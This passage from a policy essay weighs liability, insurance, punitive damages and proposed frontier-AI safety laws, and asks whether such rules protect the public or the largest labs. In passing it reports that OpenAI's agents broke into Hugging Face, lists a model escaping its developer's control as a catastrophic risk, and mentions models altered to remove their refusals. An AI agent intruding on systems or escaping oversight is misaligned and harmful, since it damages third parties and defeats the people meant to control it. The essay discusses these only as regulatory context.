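A company can owe more in damages than it is worth. Clearview AI, a New York start-up, collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sold police forces a tool to search them. An Illinois law requires companies to get people's consent before collecting such data and sets damages of $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. If Clearview had broken the law once for each of a million Illinois residents, it would have owed at least $1 billion, more than four times the roughly $225 million it was worth.

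Clearview could not pay a large sum in cash, so it settled by promising the people whose faces it had collected 23% of the company's value, about $52 million at the time. A federal judge approved the settlement in March 2025. The claimants will collect if Clearview goes public or is sold, or they can take a share of its revenue instead. More than twenty state attorneys general objected, partly because the deal did not stop Clearview from collecting faces. Their objection is strong, because the victims now receive more if the company that violated their privacy does well.

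### What insurance could do, and what insurers offer

Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive in Shavell's example. Suppose the law required the $50 million firm to insure against the whole $1 billion accident. An insurer that only covered its expected costs would charge $20 million without the precaution and $10 million with it, so the firm would spend $2 million to save $10 million. Even $150 million of insurance would bring the amount the firm and its insurer had at stake to $200 million, the break-even point for the precaution under strict liability.

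This works only if the insurer can check that the firm has taken the precaution. Otherwise the insurer will charge every firm the same, and an insured firm will have no financial reason to be careful. Insurers would therefore have to inspect developers or hire testers, as they already inspect factories and ships. Some firms could not afford the premium. In the example, that is partly the purpose, because a project that cannot pay for the harm it causes on average should not go ahead.

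Insurers, by contrast, have been moving to limit their cover for AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI from some policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced wording that removes generative AI from general liability cover. A deployer's ordinary policy may therefore not cover harm caused by its chatbot. Insurers have few past losses on which to base prices, and they fear correlated claims, because a flaw in one model could harm thousands of customers at once.

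The frontier labs have some insurance, but not much for their size. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks through the broker Aon, though one person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the property damage that California's SB 53 counts as catastrophic. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle claims. Smaller firms can buy specialised policies. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, began selling cover for losses from faulty AI tools. It assesses a model before insuring it and pays if the model later performs worse than expected, which is close to the risk-based pricing that the example needs.

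### Harms too large to insure

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil argues that courts should award punitive damages, meaning damages above the victim's loss, when a smaller accident reveals the risk of one too large for any company or insurer to pay for. The company would then pay for the catastrophe in advance, because the company or the courts might no longer exist afterwards.

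Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, which is $10 million on average. It also has a 1% chance of a $50 million accident from the same kind of failure. If the smaller accident happens, the court would add punitive damages of:

$10 million ÷ 0.01 = $1 billion

The company then faces a 1% chance of paying an extra $1 billion. This costs it $10 million on average, the same as the average harm from the catastrophic risk it would otherwise ignore. Weil would combine this with strict liability and compulsory insurance.

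Nobody knows whether the one-in-a-million figure is right. If the true chance were one in 100,000, the right award would be $10 billion, and two experts could easily disagree by more than a factor of ten. The US Supreme Court has also ruled that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and in this example they are twenty times the compensation. Courts usually reserve such awards for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil's would also apply to companies that had been careful.

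Punitive damages are also hard to combine with compulsory insurance. Some American states do not allow companies to insure against them, because the wrongdoer is supposed to feel the punishment. Without insurance, the $50 million firm would again ignore nearly all of a $1 billion award. A large penalty for a small accident also gives a developer a reason to hide it, which is already easy when the victims do not know who attacked them. A company might also learn to prevent the small accidents that courts see without making a catastrophe less likely.

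Insurers can't estimate the chance of a catastrophe better than anyone else, and if none will sell the required cover, compulsory insurance becomes a ban. The US has handled this problem for nuclear power with the Price-Anderson Act, which requires each reactor's operator to buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a shared pool, which brings the total to about $16 billion. A similar pool would give AI developers a reason to watch one another's safety. But there are far fewer frontier labs than reactors, and follower developers outside the country might never join.

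### When no one else can pay

Victims bear any losses that the companies and insurers do not cover. In a bankruptcy, lenders with a claim on particular assets are usually paid first, and people with damages claims share what remains with the other creditors. A victim may also have no one to sue. If a criminal uses a downloaded model to steal patients' records, the patients may be able to claim only from the hospital, which may also be short of money.

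Taxpayers cover part of the rest through police investigations, public healthcare and, after a disaster, emergency aid. If a public body such as Britain's AISI runs the test that goes wrong, any compensation would probably come from public money from the start. The Price-Anderson Act leaves losses above its pool to Congress, which can ask the industry or the public to pay. The European Union's new directive allows but does not require member states to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, preferably without public money.

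## Would stricter rules protect the public or the largest companies?

Liability and insurance leave the largest losses with victims and taxpayers, which is a reason to prevent the harm by law instead. In the autumn of 2026, some of the loudest calls for such a law came from the companies it would regulate. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends rules to its own advantage. An industry can do this by making the rules too expensive for newcomers to comply with, or so weak that the leading companies don't have to change anything, and critics accused Anthropic of both.

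### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

On 9 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, published an essay calling for mandatory national safety rules and endorsing four California bills, according to Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, a hostile commentary. Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI labs let in outside evaluators and jointly limit how fast they advance. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

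Amodei turned this into an outline for legislation on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) summarises its five principles:

- Developers would assess the risks of training and using a model internally, as well as the risks of releasing it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the most advanced models.
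- Evaluators would work inside each laboratory with roughly the access of an employee.
- A laboratory would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- The government could block training or deployment if a model's abilities passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

Amodei wants states to be able to set stricter rules than the federal law, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply. Anthropic already follows a milder version of the waiting period. It keeps a new frontier model out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks.

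The draft bill that Anthropic had shown to a few congressional offices in October was more cautious. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, each laboratory would pay outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. The department could ask a federal judge to halt a model, but only if the model posed an imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model, and the bill would override some state laws, including California's.

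### Too strict for newcomers or too soft on the leaders

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, told Amodei and Altman in September to go ahead and slow down. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints the post, in which he wrote that their companies hold a duopoly at the frontier and need nobody's permission. He accused them of wanting evaluators to "police competitors who aren't even at the frontier". In October he acknowledged that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies.

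His objection that the draft's compute threshold would reach start-ups holds only if Congress drops the revenue and spending conditions in the framework behind it. With those conditions, the law would cover a start-up as rich as Reflection, which raised $2 billion in 2025, if it spent $1 billion on AI research in a single year, but it would not cover Z.ai at its 2025 size. Fixed dollar thresholds will catch more companies as the industry grows, and the framework proposes reviewing its thresholds at least once a year, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

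Sacks is more convincing when he argues that the leading companies could slow down by themselves, and Anthropic's own delay supports this. But that delay does not bind Anthropic's rivals, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The main alternative is a voluntary 308-word safety pact that laboratories signed with Trump in September. David Robinson, who until recently helped lead safety work at OpenAI, called it "no substitute for hard law", according to Associated Press' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders Cheer Trump AI Self-Regulation* (2026). Trump dismissed the September calls, saying that strong regulation would bankrupt the leading companies. Sacks thinks the same companies want regulation because it would protect them, but the same rules could not both protect and bankrupt them.

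Smaller developers have also argued against the leaders. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, called Amodei's November essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. He argues that rules aimed at laboratories with many lawyers let those laboratories write the rules and keep others out. He also complains that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who could switch it off. "It's Skynet with a press office," he concluded, referring to the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. Amodei's rules would probably not apply to Argil, so Le Pogam's concern is who could challenge the leaders later.

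The French open-weight developer Mistral has taken mixed positions on EU regulation. In July 2025 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined more than 40 European business leaders in an open letter asking the EU for a two-year pause in the AI Act's main duties. They complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex" regulation. A week later Mistral signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which suggests that it could accept at least some of the duties.

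Max von Thun, who directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly campaign group, believes that many people in the leading companies sincerely fear AI. He still sees a conflict of interest, because cheaper open-weight models threaten these companies while they seek money from the public. He warns against letting them form a "safety cartel". Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* also quotes Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, who finds the timing of the calls for stricter rules suspicious. But the calls also came weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which is another explanation for their timing.

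Many safety advocates attacked Anthropic's draft as too weak. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thinks it would protect the public less than existing law does. Under the draft, a court would have to be satisfied that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and would weigh the harm to the developer. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He also warned that a president who disliked a particular company could abuse emergency powers, which is a respectable reason for limiting them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected these reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

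Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the company had taken the harm threshold from Californian law and would narrow the section on state laws. His reply appears in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Anthropic had a stake in both disputed points. The June export controls had kept its best models off the market for almost three weeks, and California was soon considering emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

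Judging by its text, the October draft is easier to criticise as weak than as a barrier to newcomers, because it would exempt most of them. The November proposals are harder to explain as self-interest. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American laboratories are seldom more than a few months apart, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would hurt the leaders most. In the same essay, however, he asks for tighter limits on chip exports to China, on Chinese use of foreign data centres and on distillation. Those measures may be sensible, but they would slow Moonshot and Z.ai, which sell cheaper rivals to Anthropic's products.

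### What compliance costs

Rules favour large firms when the cost of complying is about the same for everyone. For example, a safety programme that needs ten specialists at $500,000 each would cost $5 million a year. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, to act as an evaluator. The table compares both annual sums with budgets given in earlier sections.

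| Budget | $5 million programme | $200 million contract |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for one 10^26 training run, $70 million | 7% | 286% |
| Z.ai's research in 2025, about $400 million | 1% | 50% |
| Research at the framework's threshold, $1 billion | 0.5% | 20% |
| OpenAI's research in 2025, $19 billion | 0.03% | 1% |

The first row overstates the burden, because a developer also pays for staff, data and failed experiments. A written plan and a small safety team are affordable at this scale, but evaluators inside the company are harder to afford. A smaller laboratory would need fewer of them than Anthropic, but they would still have to learn the laboratory's premises, training systems and models. Other safety costs rise with the developer's size. OpenAI expects its new safeguards to add 20% to the compute for some training, and the same safeguards would add the same share for a start-up.

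In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that a typical high-risk system priced at €170,000, such as software that screens job applicants, would cost €6,000–7,000 to bring into compliance and another €3,000–7,500 to verify. Together that is about 5–9% of the system's price. The Commission was estimating the cost of its own proposal, and the figures do not cover frontier models.

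The best-known evidence that a technology law can favour large firms comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside vendors that supplied them with advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. One week after the law took effect, the websites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the largest vendors, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%.

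By the end of 2018 both overall effects had faded, although the effect lasted in advertising, the field regulators watched most closely. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because the GDPR has no general exemption for small vendors, while a frontier safety law puts duties on only a few developers. Under the GDPR, websites dropped small vendors they had been buying from to reduce their own legal risk. The closer parallel would be a law that made deployers responsible for the models they buy, because a cautious bank might then drop a little-known supplier and sign with OpenAI.

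Sacks has likened Amodei's plan to a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) answers that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Aviation, Amodei's model, is one of them, but two companies make most of the world's large airliners. Certification is only one reason, since airliners also cost billions to develop.

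### Who is allowed to check

If a law requires outside evaluation, a shortage of evaluators could keep newcomers out even if the duties themselves were light. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* gives the hypothetical example of a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and each appointment takes nine months. The FRONTIER Act reduces this risk by requiring licensed assessors only for its highest tier and by having Congress's audit office study the assessor market every year. Demand for assessors would still be high, because the labs in that tier could pay far more than anyone else for the same few specialists.

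Anthropic's draft avoids a licensing bottleneck by requiring evaluators only to register. Bullock objects that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer laboratories the cheapest and least bothersome audit. Cimino says Anthropic is looking for ways to stop laboratories from shopping for a lenient evaluator. Letting the government assign evaluators would address this problem more directly, and a levy on the laboratories could fund the evaluators so that taxpayers would not have to pay.

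Independence is a problem even for established evaluators. The American Conservative notes that METR has received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. METR's findings on the Hugging Face breach were critical of OpenAI, not Anthropic, so they cannot show whether the connection matters.

### Cooperation or cartel

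Amodei's September essay says that some forms of coordination among laboratories are "legally challenging" and need government support. American competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and an agreement to develop models more slowly could look very much like an agreement of that kind. An antitrust exemption would remove the legal risk, but it would also let the leading firms decide together how hard to compete.

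Officials have been sceptical, according to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". His predecessor, Lina Khan, argued that existing laws already cover dangerous products. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any laboratory with a specific concern, and the department is considering guidance. His predecessor, Jonathan Kanter, said that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because it is already legal.

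The officials have a precedent in a 2014 statement, in which the two agencies declared that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks, as opposed to prices, output or business plans. Laboratories could probably exchange warnings about a flaw or a new form of misuse on the same terms. Companies that want to agree on release dates or the size of training runs can rely on the statement much less. Guidance also cannot stop private plaintiffs or state officials from suing.

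A waiting period required by statute would avoid most of this difficulty, because each laboratory would be obeying the law rather than making a deal with its competitors, and Congress would set the length of the delay.

### When the exempt firm takes the risk

Exempting small firms can move dangerous work to them. *More on SB 53* warns that thresholds can favour large buyers, which may hand regulated work to suppliers below the threshold. Under California's law, a large company could finance a start-up's training run and license the model without taking on the law's heavier duties itself, provided it did not control the start-up. Google's deal with Character Technologies had some of these features, though it predated the law and was made for other reasons.

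Large companies currently gain little from such an arrangement because SB 53's duties cost them almost nothing. A 60- to 90-day wait would change that, since a laboratory in a close race might let an exempt partner use its new model for research that the laboratory could not yet do itself. Congress could prevent this by applying the wait to the model, regardless of who runs it. It could also count a major investor's or customer's revenue towards a start-up's threshold, but investors might then avoid the young companies that most need their money.

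### Reaching small developers without burdening all of them

Besides requiring insurance, lawmakers have several ways to regulate a dangerous small developer while leaving the others alone. One is to add duties at successive thresholds, as the FRONTIER Act does. This puts little burden on small firms but gives firms a reason to stay just below each threshold. French law adds many duties once a firm has 50 employees, and Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found unusually many firms just under that size. AI companies may be less likely to hold back their growth, since doing so would put them behind competitors. Thresholds based on compute and money also miss any developer below the lowest one, including a protein-design firm and, by Epoch AI's estimates, the maker of Kimi K2.5.

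Governments could instead pay to test small firms' models. The American testing centre completed about 40 evaluations in the 21 months to May 2026. Even if it had spent its whole budget on them, they would have cost no more than about $440,000 each on average. At that price, four evaluations a year for each of ten small developers would cost about $18 million, less than a tenth of what Anthropic pays Accenture. Harder tests would cost more, and a voluntary scheme would miss any firm that did not apply.

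Even when testing is free, a firm must pay for any fixes the tests show it has to make. American meat inspection, which Malone News offers as a classic case of capture, is a warning that free testing may not be enough to protect small firms. The large Chicago packers supported federal inspection, and in 1906 they made sure that the Treasury kept paying for the inspectors. The economist Patrick Newman argues that the system still helped them by extending federal compliance requirements to their smaller competitors.

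A third approach puts duties on the companies that small developers depend on. The US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report large AI training runs. Providers already have the billing records, so the direct cost would be modest, but Google, Amazon and Microsoft would learn more about the plans of start-ups that compete with them. The rule would not cover developers that own their chips or rent them abroad. It would also not cover small runs, such as training a biology model with 10^24 operations, which 1,000 H100s could do in about twelve days at full speed for roughly $700,000.

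Model-hosting sites could require a developer's name and a test report before listing a strong model. If such a rule had covered OpenRouter, it would have identified Z.ai as the maker of Ox Alpha from the first day. It could also cover models altered to remove their refusals, which Catherine Flick of the University of Staffordshire says are widely available on Hugging Face. Hosts much smaller than the frontier labs would have to do the work, and a developer could still publish on its own website or keep the model private.

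Finally, regulators could have the power to designate a particular developer or model for stricter rules, as the European Commission can for general-purpose models below its compute threshold. Most small firms would pay nothing, but all of them would face some uncertainty, and officials could use the power to favour or punish a company. Published criteria and a right of appeal would limit such abuse. The EU's version does not cover narrow biological models, and any version depends on officials noticing the model in time. If officials had designated GLM-5.2 when American testers published their assessment, the rules would have applied to Z.ai but not to the people who had already downloaded the weights.
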